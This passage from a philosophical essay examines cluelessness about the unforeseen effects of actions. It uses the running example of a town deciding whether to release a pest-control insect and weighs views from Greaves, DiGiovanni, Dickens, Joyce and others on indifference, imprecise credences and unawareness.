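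Many philosophers reject the principle for this reason, including James Lenman, whose argument about cluelessness Greaves is answering. She thinks they go too far. If someone is about to toss a coin and you know nothing about whether it is fair, a credence of 0.5 in heads seems right. Statisticians who use medical trials to estimate how likely a treatment is to help usually start from a flat prior, which is a form of indifference, so a person who rejected the principle completely would have no grounds for following her doctor's advice. Greaves concludes that only the unrestricted principle is false. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions, but thinks we can recognise some cases where the principle applies, including precise counterparts. Another diagnosis, which she credits to Roger White, is that people judge too quickly that their evidence is symmetric.

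In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva tries to save the principle by restating it in terms of which propositions a person is more confident in, without numbers. Eva defends one restatement and rejects another because it leads to plainly irrational beliefs. But even a successful restatement would not be enough for the town, which also needs to know how large the unforeseen harms and benefits would be. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes, and that her distinction between simple cases and complex ones, where people have conflicting reasons they can't weigh, fails.

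Greaves does not apply indifference to the complex cases. So even if her defence of indifference succeeds, it supports Symmetry only for the part of the catch-all where swapping the options makes no difference to the evidence.

### What a discovery does to a balanced catch-all

DiGiovanni's main objection to Symmetry is that a balanced catch-all stops being balanced when someone thinks of a new possibility. Suppose his advocate for digital minds starts with a catch-all that favours neither advocacy nor doing nothing, and then thinks of a way advocacy could backfire. This gives her some reason to be more pessimistic about the rest of the catch-all, and perhaps some reason to be more optimistic about it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these reasons were exactly equally strong.

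If discovering a new consideration changes someone's expectation, this doesn't show that the considerations she hadn't conceived of were unbalanced in expectation before. By the law of total expectation, a person's present expectation of a quantity is the average of the expectations she would have after each thing she might learn, weighted by how likely she is to learn it. Someone about to win or lose £1 on a fair coin toss has an expected gain of zero, although she knows that the toss will change it to plus or minus £1.

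Let X be the net contribution of everything in the town's catch-all today. By the end of the month, the town will have thought of a new danger, a new benefit or neither. Suppose its expectations are as follows.

| By the end of the month | Probability | Contribution of the discovery | Contribution of what is still unconceived | Expected X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New danger | 0.3 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
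| New benefit | 0.1 | +5 | +1 | +6 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted average | – | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

All three results, including finding nothing, would move X away from zero, but X is still zero today. The moves can differ in size and likelihood, as long as their average, weighted by the town's probabilities, is zero.

The −3 in the top row is what native plants contributed earlier. To keep X at zero after that discovery, the town would have to raise its estimate of the rest of the catch-all, but the law doesn't require this. X can fall when the town finds a danger, provided that X would have risen if the town had found something else.

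The table does rule out Symmetry as a permanent policy for this town. If the town plans to treat whatever is still unconceived as balanced after every discovery, the fourth column becomes all zeros. The town would then expect X to be −0.4, so it should put X at −0.4 now. It can treat the catch-all as balanced both today and after every possible discovery only if it expects the next discovery to contribute nothing on average. A town that expects to find dangers before benefits may not be able to treat the catch-all as balanced at both times.

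### A town that has already made discoveries

DiGiovanni's objection is stronger against people who have already discovered a lot. The moves balance across everything the town might find, but they need not balance across the particular things it has already found.

Suppose again that there are 20 considerations of equal weight, and that the town has found eight positives and two negatives. Before these discoveries, the uniform prior, the regulator's report of ten of each kind and the independent coin tosses all gave an expected total of zero. After them, the uniform prior gives an expected 7.5 positives and 2.5 negatives among the other ten, a net of +5. The regulator's report implies that the other ten are two positives and eight negatives, a net of −6. Only the coin tosses still give an expected net of zero for the other ten.

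The town can therefore keep Symmetry if it thinks that considerations turn out positive or negative like coin tosses. But that is a substantive claim about the world, and not knowing the direction is no reason to believe it. A town that is unsure could take an average instead. Suppose it doesn't know whether to trust the regulator, and would use the uniform prior if it distrusted the regulator. If it gives equal credence to the regulator being trustworthy and untrustworthy, it should estimate the net at −0.5. The estimate would be exactly zero only if its credence that it should distrust the regulator were 6/11.

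DiGiovanni considers the reply that the optimistic and pessimistic updates cancel out in expectation, and answers that treating them as balanced adds precision people don't have. A Bayesian who prefers exact numbers could agree that the updates aren't balanced and use −0.5. DiGiovanni would say that the town has no good grounds for any particular weighting, so a range, here from −6 to +5, describes its view better. Someone who gives up Symmetry can accept either response, and the choice depends on whether the town can justify the weights.

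Here, −0.5 may be close enough to zero, but only because the town used those weights and all the considerations matter equally.

### Whether the moves still balance when awareness grows

The law of total expectation is a theorem about the credences a person has at one time. It connects the town's expectation of X today with its expectation today on the supposition that it finds a danger. It does not guarantee that the town will have the second expectation when it finds one. Conditionalisation normally ensures this, but the town can't conditionalise on a hypothesis it has never conceived.

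Steele and Stefánsson propose Awareness Reflection, a principle that could fill the gap. Like the Weak Reflection Principle, it makes a person's present credence a weighted average of the credences she might move to, but each weight is how likely she thinks she is to move to that credence. It applies only when she predicts that she will become more aware and that nothing else will happen in the meantime.

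In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. Your credence is 0.4 that it will be sunny, 0.4 that it will be cloudy and 0.2 that there will be some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You expect that when you think of it, your credences in sun and cloud will become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Your expected future credence in each is therefore 0.4, the same as your current credence, so you satisfy the principle even though you are certain that your credences will change. You are also certain to violate reverse Bayesianism, because you now think sun and cloud equally likely and will then think one three times as likely as the other.

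They offer two arguments for the principle. One is that it would be odd not to trust someone who is exactly like you except more aware. The other is that a bookmaker could exploit you if you didn't trust her. Suppose your credence in sun is 0.6 conditional on your more aware self having a credence of 0.4. The bookmaker sells you a £1 bet on sun for 60p, to be called off if your credence doesn't become 0.4, and buys it back for 40p if it does. You have then lost 20p whether or not it is sunny, and a side bet can ensure that you also lose money if your credence doesn't become 0.4.

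To use the principle, the town needs only credences about how its opinions might move, such as the 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in the table, not a prediction of what it will think of. If it has no such credences, the principle doesn't constrain it, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has good grounds for them when the question is how advocacy for digital minds will affect the whole future. Steele and Stefánsson also exclude cases where something else interferes with a person's thinking, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that changes her whole outlook. The principle also constrains only what a person expects now. Steele and Stefánsson think more or less any change of opinion is permissible once her awareness grows, so a town that expected to move to −4 might reasonably end up somewhere else.

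Within these limits, Awareness Reflection shows that a balanced catch-all is coherent, but it doesn't support Symmetry over the alternatives. A town that puts X at −1 today and expects on average to put it at −1 next month also satisfies the principle. Steele and Stefánsson themselves describe a policymaker who is considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They think she might reasonably judge the catch-all to be negative, because the unforeseen results of major technological changes have been disruptive.

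### Two hidden piles

In 2026 the forum writer Michael Dickens defended the idea that unknown effects cancel out. He entered his essay in a competition that Tremlett and Aldred set up for responses to DiGiovanni's argument (*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, 2026).

Dickens imagines that Alice has two piles of heavy objects, hidden from him, and asks him which is heavier. She is right-handed, so she may have put more on the right. But English speakers tend to think from left to right, so she may have favoured the left. Neither reason seems much stronger than the other. Dickens would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he thinks it is reasonable to expect them to balance on average, and wrong to say that he can't have a view.

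Alice then takes an object from the left pile and shows him that it is a pebble. The left pile is now one pebble lighter, but Dickens is inclined to think it is probably the heavier one. If she picked at random from all the objects, the pebble is more likely to have come from the bigger pile.

Some figures show how this works. Suppose there are 100 identical pebbles, and it is equally likely that the left pile has 60 and the right 40, or the reverse. After a pebble comes from the left, the credence that the left pile had 60 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The piles now hold either 59 and 40 or 39 and 60, so the left pile's expected lead is

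0.6 × 19 − 0.4 × 21 = 3 pebbles.

If the pebble had come from the right, he would have expected the right pile to lead by 3. So Dickens can expect the piles to balance while knowing that the next pebble will change that expectation, as the law of total expectation allows. He notes that the reasoning would be different if Alice had picked a pile at random and then taken a pebble from it. The pebble would then carry no information about which pile was bigger, and he would expect the left pile to be one pebble lighter.

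A commenter objected that the pebble doesn't test whether the earlier reasons cancelled out. The pebble is so much more relevant than Alice's right-handedness that it overrides those reasons, and Dickens doesn't need to assume anything about how they balanced. The commenter suggested a more trivial consideration, in which a weak wind blows some dust from one pile onto the other. If Dickens's credence was exactly 0.5 before, he should now bet on the dustier pile.

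This seems to be a better test. If the dust weighs a thousandth of a pebble, it decides the matter only if the other reasons cancel to within about that much. Dickens could still accept the bet without embarrassment, because if someone offers him even odds on whichever pile he likes, he has to pick one, and the dust may be the best reason he has. But it is hard to believe that right-handedness and reading direction balance that precisely.

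### Mild sweetening

Philosophers call a small improvement like the dust a mild sweetening. If two options are exactly equally good, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. If they are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, a small enough improvement to one leaves them incomparable. This is called insensitivity to mild sweetening.

When the town's distributions put d anywhere from −30 to 30, the advantage of release ranged from −1 to 11. With a further benefit of 0.1, the range becomes −0.9 to 11.1. This still includes zero, so the town can't say that release is better. With a further benefit of 2, the range becomes 1 to 13, and release is better under every distribution.

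DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that people should sometimes suspend judgement about which of two outcomes is more likely. In one of his examples, a person considers a campaign to pause AI development and, after a lot of thought, can't say whether a pause would make a catastrophe for humanity more or less likely. She gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who have signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the number grows to 40,000, she has slightly more evidence for a pause. If she had thought the two outcomes equally likely before, she would now have to favour the pause, but DiGiovanni thinks she arguably still has no idea which is more likely.

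Dickens does not share this intuition. If the number of signatures grows faster than he expected, he thinks he has learned something. He admits that if his opinion wavers at 34,000 signatures, it will probably still waver at 40,000, but he says this is because each bit of further thought changes his credence more than 6,000 extra signatures do. He thinks he has a credence all along, which may change as he reflects, and he is content to act on the one he has when he stops. He also can't imagine finding two cases unequally plausible without finding one of them stronger.

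DiGiovanni replied that he had described mild sweetening as a consequence of imprecise credences, not as an argument for them. He said the intuition behind the pause example is that any definite answer would be arbitrary.

Dickens explains the wavering well. People who are bad at arithmetic also waver about the answer to a long multiplication, even though it has only one right answer. But his explanation gives him no reason to settle on zero. If he thought about Alice's piles for another minute, he might decide that the left one was heavier by half a pebble, and he could act on that guess just as readily. So one can reject imprecise credences, as Dickens does, without accepting Symmetry.

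### What is left of Symmetry

Symmetry is supposed to hold for every pair of options, but it can fail for some pairs even if the surprises are evenly balanced. Suppose the unconceived effects of a full release are equally likely to be worth +30 or −30, while keeping the insect caged has no unconceived effects. Symmetry then holds between those two options. In a third option, the town first releases insects that can't breed and goes ahead with the full release only if nothing bad happens. If a bad surprise would show up during the trial and do only 5 units of harm, this option's average value under the catch-all is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5, compared with zero for the other two.

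For a single pair of options, effects that have precise counterparts, such as the delayed traffic, plausibly cancel exactly. For everything else in the catch-all, the town can coherently expect a net effect of zero, but it needs a positive reason to do so, such as evidence that considerations do turn out like coin tosses.

The town can also decide without assuming that d is zero. Greaves asks whether the unforeseeable effects would reverse the verdict based on the foreseeable ones. To answer that, the town only needs a limit on how bad the unforeseeable effects could be. Release is ahead by 5 units, so it stays ahead as long as 0.2d is above −5, which means d is above −25. A long record of similar releases could justify that limit, even if it left the town unsure whether d was positive or negative. For effects on all beings everywhere, DiGiovanni thinks that nobody has the evidence to set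 such a limit.

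## Asymmetric reasons without asymmetric hypotheses

A councillor who believes that the catch-all counts against release can't support her belief with an example, because a possibility leaves the catch-all as soon as she names it. She needs a reason about unconceived possibilities in general. In the *AMA* of July 2026, DiGiovanni discussed such reasons with a forum user who was posting questions for Anthropic's AI model Claude.

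### What the reason has to be about

The discussion began with the sets of probability distributions that DiGiovanni uses to represent imprecise credences. He calls two options incomparable if each is better than the other under some distribution in the set. His argument therefore requires at least one distribution under which a project is better than doing nothing, and at least one under which it is worse. The questioner asked what qualifies a distribution for the set and suggested two standards. Under non-exclusion, the set contains every distribution that a person's evidence and principles don't rule out. Under positive support, each distribution also needs a "sponsor", meaning a consideration she has conceived that motivates weighing things up that way.

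The questioner saw a problem with unbalanced views of the catch-all. The reason for holding one might be a specific way for a project to backfire, or a theory about biased search. In either case, the person has already conceived of it, so it belongs in her awareness set and she can weigh it there. The questioner therefore asked why she should also include unbalanced distributions for the catch-all.

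DiGiovanni answered in the *AMA* that this conflated two claims. The first is that someone who does not spread her credence symmetrically over some hypotheses must think they differ in some respect. The second is that she must be explicitly aware of a particular pair of them that is not symmetric. He finds the first very plausible but rejects the second.

Auditors rely on this distinction. If an auditor learns that a manager's bonus depends on reported profit, she can expect the errors she hasn't found to overstate profit more often than they understate it, even if she doesn't suspect any particular entry in the accounts.

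The questioner agreed that the second claim was false and offered a more careful one, that any reason for treating the hypotheses as asymmetric must itself be something we have conceived, whether or not it concerns particular hypotheses. This seems right, and it fits DiGiovanni's practice. He has conceived of the reasons he cites, such as biases in how people search for hypotheses.

But the town can't weigh such a reason in the same way as its other considerations. Damage to native plants is one way release could go wrong, so once the town has thought of it, the town can estimate its value and subtract it from the 5-unit advantage. The fact that the breeder drew up the list is evidence about what the list leaves out, not another way for release to go wrong, so it has no value of its own to subtract. Instead, it should change the town's estimate of d, the average advantage of release if the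 catch-all is true. The questioner is right that the town can weigh the reason, and DiGiovanni is right that it can make the catch-all lopsided.

### Joyce's urn

The questioner tested the two standards on a case from the philosopher James M. Joyce, which Mogensen (2019) quotes in *Maximal cluelessness*. Someone draws a coin with a black side and a grey side from an urn. A coin's bias is its chance of landing grey, and for every coin in the urn with bias x, there is another with bias 1 − x. What should your credence be that the coin will land grey?

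If every coin is equally likely to be drawn, the average chance of grey for any matching pair is

[x + (1 − x)] / 2 = 1/2.

This holds for every pair, so it holds for the whole urn. For example, four coins with biases of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 have an average bias of 0.5, though none of them is fair. You can therefore be certain that your coin favours one side and still have a credence of 1/2 in grey.

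DiGiovanni accepted this verdict. The questioner took it to show that a distribution may be consistent with the evidence and still not belong in the set, because nothing rules out a coin that lands grey 90% of the time. But a possible chance of 0.9 is different from a permissible credence of 0.9. You know that a coin with a 0.9 chance of grey is as likely as one with a 0.1 chance, and you would be ignoring this if your credence in grey were 0.9. Even the non-exclusion standard can therefore give a credence of 1/2, so the urn example does not favor either standard.

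The urn is also an imperfect model for a catch-all about which the town knows nothing, because the 1/2 depends on knowing that the coins come in matching pairs. Suppose instead that you know nothing about the coins' biases. Your evidence still favours neither side, and you could respect that with either a credence of 1/2 or a set of credences from 0.1 to 0.9, which treats grey and black alike because it extends equally far on both sides of 1/2. Joyce prefers sets when evidence is ambiguous. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes him as saying that such evidence calls for the whole family of credence functions it does not exclude. So people who agree to treat the two sides symmetrically could still disagree about whether to use a single number.

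### Four states of evidence

Suppose the unconceived possibilities would, on balance, make release either 30 units better than keeping the insect caged or 30 units worse. If p is the town's credence that they would make it better, then

d = 30p − 30(1 − p) = 60p − 30,

which is zero when p is 1/2. What p should be depends on the town's evidence.

| State of the evidence | Example | p |
|---|---|---|
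| No reason to expect an imbalance | The town knows nothing that bears on the direction | 1/2, if the principle of indifference applies |
| A reason with a known direction | The breeder drew up the list | Below 1/2 |
| A reason to expect an imbalance in an unknown direction | A clerk lost a page that contained only harms or only benefits | 1/2, if the two are equally likely |
| Conflicting reasons | The breeder drew up the list, but the town's insurer then spent a month looking only for harms | Disputed |

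The lost page works like Joyce's urn. Nobody remembers what was on it. Suppose p should be 0.8 if the page listed benefits and 0.2 if it listed harms, so that d is either +18 or −18. If the town thinks the two cases are equally likely, p is 0.5 and d is zero. The town is sure that its list is lopsided, but that is no reason to favour either option.

With the breeder and the insurer, the town has one reason to expect that harms are missing and another to expect that benefits are missing, but the two reasons are not symmetric. In the case of the lost page, swapping "release" and "keep caged" throughout the evidence would leave it unchanged. Here, the same swap would describe a different situation, in which the breeder's list is biased towards keeping the insect caged and the insurer has spent a month looking for the harms of doing so. The town could still judge that the two reasons balance,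 but it couldn't infer this from symmetry and would need to compare the breeder's motive for leaving things out with the insurer's month of one-sided searching.

DiGiovanni and defenders of Symmetry disagree about conflicting reasons. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the net direction of unconceived consequences does not imply that the good and bad ones are precisely symmetric. The lost page does not contradict him, because p is 1/2 there due to the matching evidence, and ignorance of the direction would not have been enough. He meant consequences we have ambiguous information about, and complained after the essay competition that some entrants had taken him to mean ones we have no information about. He claims that there are positive grounds for expecting weighty considerations on both sides, and that nobody can tell how they compare. He also denied that the mere possibility of unconceived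 objections to an action is a reason against preferring it.

This is close to what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, which has three conditions: a person has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one option would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, she has some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another. The lost page gives no reason to favour either side, so it meets neither of the first two conditions. The breeder's list meets one of them. The town meets all three only if it has both the breeder's list and the insurer's search and can't compare them.

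DiGiovanni regards unawareness as a major source of complex cluelessness but keeps the two ideas separate. Someone could be unsure how to weigh reasons she fully understands. She could also think that unawareness requires some addition to Bayesian theory without agreeing that it leaves her clueless.

Most real decisions probably involve a few conflicting reasons. Even in Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road, holding up the traffic makes drivers burn a little more fuel, but it may also make them drive a little more slowly and safely. These reasons don't mirror each other either, but they are too weak to make the decision hard. Whether conflicting reasons prevent a decision therefore depends partly on how much they could matter.

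### Biases, reversals and well-adapted systems

DiGiovanni's first general reason is biased search. Two of the biases he lists, a taste for action and an excessive fear of risk, have known and opposite directions. Together they are conflicting reasons, since they have different causes and there is no obvious way to compare their strength. The others, such as personal interests and chance reading, give us reason to expect a lopsided sample, but usually no reason to expect it to lean towards a particular option. By themselves they resemble the lost page and would leave p at 1/2. Adding more of them makes an imbalance more likely without making its direction harder to judge.

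His second reason is the record of past reversals, which he takes as evidence of more to come. In the *AMA*, West asked for the clearest example of a reversal, meaning a case in which a new consideration moved someone's estimates from a narrow range on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. The clearest cases West knew, such as rescuing Hitler as a child, seemed to him to be simple cluelessness.

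One of DiGiovanni's examples was the early effort to raise awareness of the dangers of advanced AI, which may have backfired by encouraging people to found companies that build it. West doubted that those involved had ever been confident that it would help. He guessed that most of them would have given a range of estimates of its effect, with zero well inside the range. The risk of backfiring was also known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the risk of drawing attention to something harmful, and West remembered someone telling him at a 2015 conference that one AI safety institute was doing more harm than good for this reason.

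DiGiovanni thinks West is asking for too much. He calls a positive verdict robust if it does not depend on arbitrary choices about how to allow for what one has missed. A person can believe her verdict is robust while being very unsure how much good the project will do. If a new consideration moves her from a wide range centred above zero to a wide range centred below it, that is some evidence that her first verdict was not robust. He adds that West's kind of reversal would be hard to find in work on the far future, because most people who do that work already accept that they should be very uncertain.

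The case for revising our views in a particular direction also depends on whether people misjudged risks they knew about, as West thought, or were only coarsely aware of them, as DiGiovanni replied. If people knew that a project might backfire and repeatedly gave this too little weight, they should now give it more. If the danger had never occurred to them, the main lesson is that unconceived considerations can be large. DiGiovanni's diagnosis falls between these two, and he counts coarse awareness as evidence for his induction. But if the same general risk keeps turning out to be worse than expected, the natural response is to become more pessimistic about projects that carry it, which is different from having no idea whether they do more good than harm.

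The frequency of reversals matters too. Suppose 100 earlier releases looked good when towns approved them, and 30 later turned out to have done more harm than good. Those 30 show that unforeseen effects can outweigh foreseen ones. But the other 70 still look good, so if the gains and losses were of similar size, the record favours release. It would count against release if the reversals outnumbered the successes or the losses were much larger than the gains. If the town knew about the 30 reversals but not the number of successes, it couldn't tell whether the record favoured release.

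Systems whose parts are already well adjusted to one another provide a better example of a general reason with a direction. If a dial is one unit from its best setting, turning it less than two units in a random direction has an even chance of improving the setting, but turning it more than two units makes the setting worse in either direction. The biologist Ronald Fisher argued along these lines in 1930 that a large random mutation will almost always harm a well-adapted organism.

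The species around the town have been adapting to one another for thousands of years. The councillor can therefore expect an insect that breeds and spreads to do them more harm than good, although she can't say which species will suffer or how. She has an asymmetric reason without an asymmetric hypothesis, and it seems a reasonable ground for making d negative.

Her reason has limits. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, so a well-adapted system may not be close to the best one for the town's harvest. The pest may also have disturbed the system already, in which case an insect that controls the pest could undo some of the damage. And the town did not pick the insect at random. Steele and Stefánsson's policymaker, who expects the surprises from cooling the planet to be bad, can use a similar reason, with similar limits. That reason is much less useful to someone who cares equally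 about all beings everywhere, because nobody has shown that the world's present course is close to the best one for all those beings.

### One credence or a set of them

Suppose the town must set p knowing about both the breeder and the insurer. It starts with even odds that the unconceived possibilities favour release. Learning that the breeder drew up the list multiplies these odds by a factor a below 1, and learning of the insurer's search multiplies them by a factor b above 1. If the two reasons are independent, the final odds are a × b, and p is 1/2 only if this product is exactly 1.

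Someone who believes in precise credences will estimate both factors. With a at 1/3 and b at 2, the odds are 2 to 3, so p is 0.4 and d is −6. Since the catch-all has a credence of 0.2, it reduces the 5-unit advantage by 1.2 units, and the town should release the insect. Greaves describes the orthodox version of this view, on which each of us settles "by whatever means" on her own credences and then compares expected values. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* adopts it as the solution to the whole problem. This view even permits lopsided credences held for no reason, so it conflicts with the claim DiGiovanni found very plausible.

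Philosophers disagree about whether this is good enough. Greaves calls it the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct, as Lewis (2023) recounts in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. Mogensen has called it naive. He thinks our uncertainty about all the effects of giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, is too profound for a precise value or probability distribution to summarise. Lewis thinks people in this position do have credences, but fragile ones, which a little more information could change a lot. DiGiovanni replies to this general approach that a fragile credence is still a credence, and that suspending judgement is not the same as having one.

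According to DiGiovanni, Lewis also argues that our intuitions about which action is better need only be slightly more reliable than chance to favour one action. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence of how reliable these intuitions are on questions about the far future. Success at short-term forecasting is weak evidence that they are reliable, but the biases that shape which hypotheses occur to us are evidence against it. So we again have conflicting reasons, this time about how far to trust an intuition.

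Those who prefer sets of credences would say that the town can't estimate a and b so exactly. Suppose it can say only that a is between 1/4 and 1/2 and that b is between 1.5 and 5. The final odds are then between 0.375 and 2.5, so p is between about 0.27 and 0.71. The town could narrow this to one number by assigning weights to the values in between, but DiGiovanni objects that there is often no privileged way to choose the weights.

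The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle to show that sets of credences lead to absurd results. In a version of it, you have no idea whether a neighbouring town's release did more good or more harm, but a friend knows. She writes the true answer, "good" or "harm", on the heads side of a fair coin and the other word on the tails side. She then paints over the coin's original markings, so that you can see the words but can't tell which side is heads. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "good" facing up.

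You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the release did more good, so your credences in these two propositions must be equal. Your credence in heads was 1/2 before the toss, and you seem to have learned nothing about the coin or the release from seeing the word "good". If neither credence should change, your credence that the release did more good must have been 1/2 from the start, and a set of credences from 0.3 to 0.7 would have been a mistake.

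Joyce accepts that your credence in heads changes. The usual way to update a set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to conditionalise each distribution in it separately. Take a distribution that gives "the release did more good" a probability of c. The probability that "good" lands facing up is c/2 + (1 − c)/2, or 1/2. The probability of heads, given that "good" is facing up, is therefore

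(c/2) / (1/2) = c.

When c ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, your credence in heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the same range, which philosophers call dilation. The range alone does not show that every distribution in the set gives heads and "the release did more good" the same probability. The encyclopedia warns in general that such summaries leave out part of what a person believes.

Looking at a fair coin can also change a precise credence about how it landed, though it does seem odd to become less sure by looking. If you had a credence of 0.7 that the release did more good, seeing "good" should raise your credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.7, because the true answer is on the heads side and "good" is probably the true answer. Your credence in heads stays the same only if your credence in "good" was exactly 1/2. White's argument is therefore most persuasive if you had no reasons at all, since many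 people already find 1/2 natural in that case. If you had strong but conflicting reasons, seeing "good" would be evidence for heads on some ways of weighing them and against heads on others, which makes Joyce's answer look much less strange.

Elga reaches White's conclusion with a different argument. He uses a sequence of bets to argue that perfectly rational people have precise credences whatever their evidence. His argument concerns what someone with imprecise credences may choose, so its strength depends on her decision rule.

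### What belongs in the set

A defender of sets still has to say which distributions belong in the set. Admitting every distribution that isn't strictly ruled out lets in too many. Nothing strictly rules out that the unconceived effects of release are all good, or that they are all bad, so p could be anything from 0 to 1. The same standard would admit wild distributions for everyday choices, such as what to have for lunch, and would make those options incomparable too. DiGiovanni thinks we can make everyday comparisons, so he needs a stricter standard.

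Positive support is stricter, but it is hard to apply when reasons conflict. The breeder's motive supports a value of a below 1, and the insurer's search supports a value of b above 1. Neither gives much support to any particular pair of values. If every distribution needed a consideration to support its exact weighting of the two reasons, the set might be empty.

In the *AMA*, DiGiovanni said that he used neither standard exactly, and that nobody, including those with precise credences, has a complete standard. His rough method is to set credences as a precise Bayesian would, but to include all the candidate distributions whenever picking one seems arbitrary. This gives a range for the town and 1/2 for Joyce's urn, where the pairing of the coins leaves no arbitrary choice to make.

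The ends of the range are still a problem. DiGiovanni asks how it helps to pick two arbitrary numbers instead of one. He answers that the principles we use to form beliefs are vague, so any exact description of those beliefs will involve some arbitrary choices, but that this doesn't justify making more of them. He would treat an interval as a rough guide to how much evidence it would take to change the person's mind. With odds between 0.375 and 2.5, for example, the town would need further evidence that multiplied the odds by more than about 2.7 before every distribution made the unconceived possibilities more likely to favour release than the cage. It would need evidence that divided the odds by more than 2.5 before every distribution made them more likely to favour the cage.

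That answer seems fair when the approximate width of the range is already clear and only its ends are in question, but it is less helpful when people disagree about the width. One councillor may feel that 1/3 is a sensible estimate of a, while another calls every number between 0.1 and 0.9 equally arbitrary. DiGiovanni's method gives the second councillor a wider set, but it gives no way to tell whether she was too quick to call the choice arbitrary.

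He thinks that the range need not always stay wide. He told another participant in the *AMA* that some amount of information and modelling would, in principle, end our cluelessness about the far future. But he thinks this would be very hard to achieve, because a theory would have to capture an enormously complicated web of causes while remaining simple enough to use.

### Two follow-up questions

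The questioner ended with two more questions, which DiGiovanni did not answer in the thread. The first was whether he would treat the catch-all like Joyce's urn if he set aside his arguments about biased search and new discoveries and had no other reason for asymmetry.

DiGiovanni's later writing suggests that he might. When clarifying his argument after the competition, he imagined a person who, for every x, has exactly as much reason to think that her fully informed self would give a comparison the value x as the value −x. He said that she should expect the value to be zero. A person with no reasons on either side arguably meets this condition, since she has no reason for x and none for −x. But DiGiovanni may have had in mind someone with positive evidence that the two sides match, as in the urn, and the unknown urn shows why this matters. He also believes that we have reasons on both sides,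 so even a clear yes would not commit him to a balanced catch-all.

The second question was whether the biases he describes support only a limited spread of views about the catch-all, or an unlimited one. To settle the matter, the town needs to limit both how far its reasons could tilt p and how large the unconceived effects could be. With p between 0.27 and 0.71 and effects of 30 units, the catch-all changes the advantage of release by between −2.7 and +2.6 units. Release therefore stays ahead by at least 2.3 units, even though the town never decided whether the breeder's motive or the insurer's search was the stronger reason. If the unconceived effects would be worth 100 units either way, the advantage runs from −4.1 to 13.6, and the town can't say which option is better. This happens once the effects exceed about 55 units.

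DiGiovanni's own worked example also uses a limited spread. It concerns AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. DiGiovanni divides the future into those where AIs with such goals take over, those where benevolent or malevolent humans shape what happens, and a catch-all for everything else. In one version, the research lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.002 and raises the probability of the benevolent future by the same amount. He puts the value of the takeover future at 0.1 and the benevolent one at 0.6, so the research gains

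0.002 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.001.

In another version, only 0.0004 of that probability goes to the benevolent future and 0.0016 goes to the catch-all. If the catch-all is worth −0.2, the research loses about 0.0003. He lets the value of the catch-all range only from −0.2 to 1.5, which is enough to change the verdict. In the second version, any value below −0.025 would change it.

So DiGiovanni could concede that the spread is limited and keep his conclusion, provided the limits are wide enough. But he says he made up the numbers, and that this is the point, since nobody has reason to choose narrower ranges. He holds that comparisons should be severely imprecise *unless* someone can argue for further constraints. In practice this puts him closer to non-exclusion than his answer in the *AMA* suggested, because a distribution stays in the set until somebody finds a reason to remove it. The questioner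 was asking for a reason to include it in the first place. For the research on AI control, that would be evidence about biased search, past reversals or something similar that makes a value below −0.025 worth taking seriously. DiGiovanni's general remarks about bias do not provide such evidence.

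## From credences about the catch-all to a choice

Even if the councillors agree on a credence of 0.2 in the catch-all, and on how far their conflicting reasons might shift it, they still need a rule for turning those opinions into a vote to release the insect or keep it caged.

### A utility for the unknown

One rule is to give an unknown outcome a value, like any other outcome. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for her to follow this rule. They add an item, x, to the known consequences to stand for "none of the above". Her utility for x is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her.

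In their example, a patient chooses between two medications, each of which may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect. The older one has been used for years without side effects, so she gives x no credence if she takes it, but some credence if she takes the new one. Suppose success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. The old medication succeeds with probability 0.7. The new one succeeds with probability 0.65, fails with probability 0.25 and has an unforeseen side effect with probability 0.1. If u is her utility for x, the new medication is worth 0.65 + 0.1u, which is more than 0.7 only if u is above 0.5. If she left out x and kept the ratio between success and failure, she would give the new medication a chance of success of 0.65/0.9, or about 72%, and would take it however low u was.

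Karni and Vierø infer u from a person's choices between bets, and allow only bets that someone could settle afterwards. A bet can promise the new consequence, whatever it may be, on condition that one turns up. It can't promise "something we haven't thought of" in the case where nothing new turns up, because nobody could deliver it.

To use this rule, the town would have to choose u, and the theory doesn't help because fearful and excited people satisfy its conditions equally well. The theory also assigns the same u to all unknown consequences. If x has a probability of 0.2 whichever option the town picks, it contributes 0.2u − 0.2u = 0 to the comparison. So fear of the unknown counts against release only if release is more likely than the cage to lead to something unforeseen. A councillor who thinks the unforeseen results of release would be worse than those of the cage needs a separate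 value for each.

### A range of expected values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the single value with a range, which he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. The calculation starts with the hypotheses a person has conceived, plus the catch-all. Each covers many possible worlds that she can't picture in full, so she uses a few rough scenarios in their place and gives each scenario w a value V(w). Since she can't weigh the scenarios precisely, she has a set of probability distributions over them. For each distribution p in the set, she calculates

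EV_p(A) = the sum, over all scenarios w, of p(w | A) × V(w).

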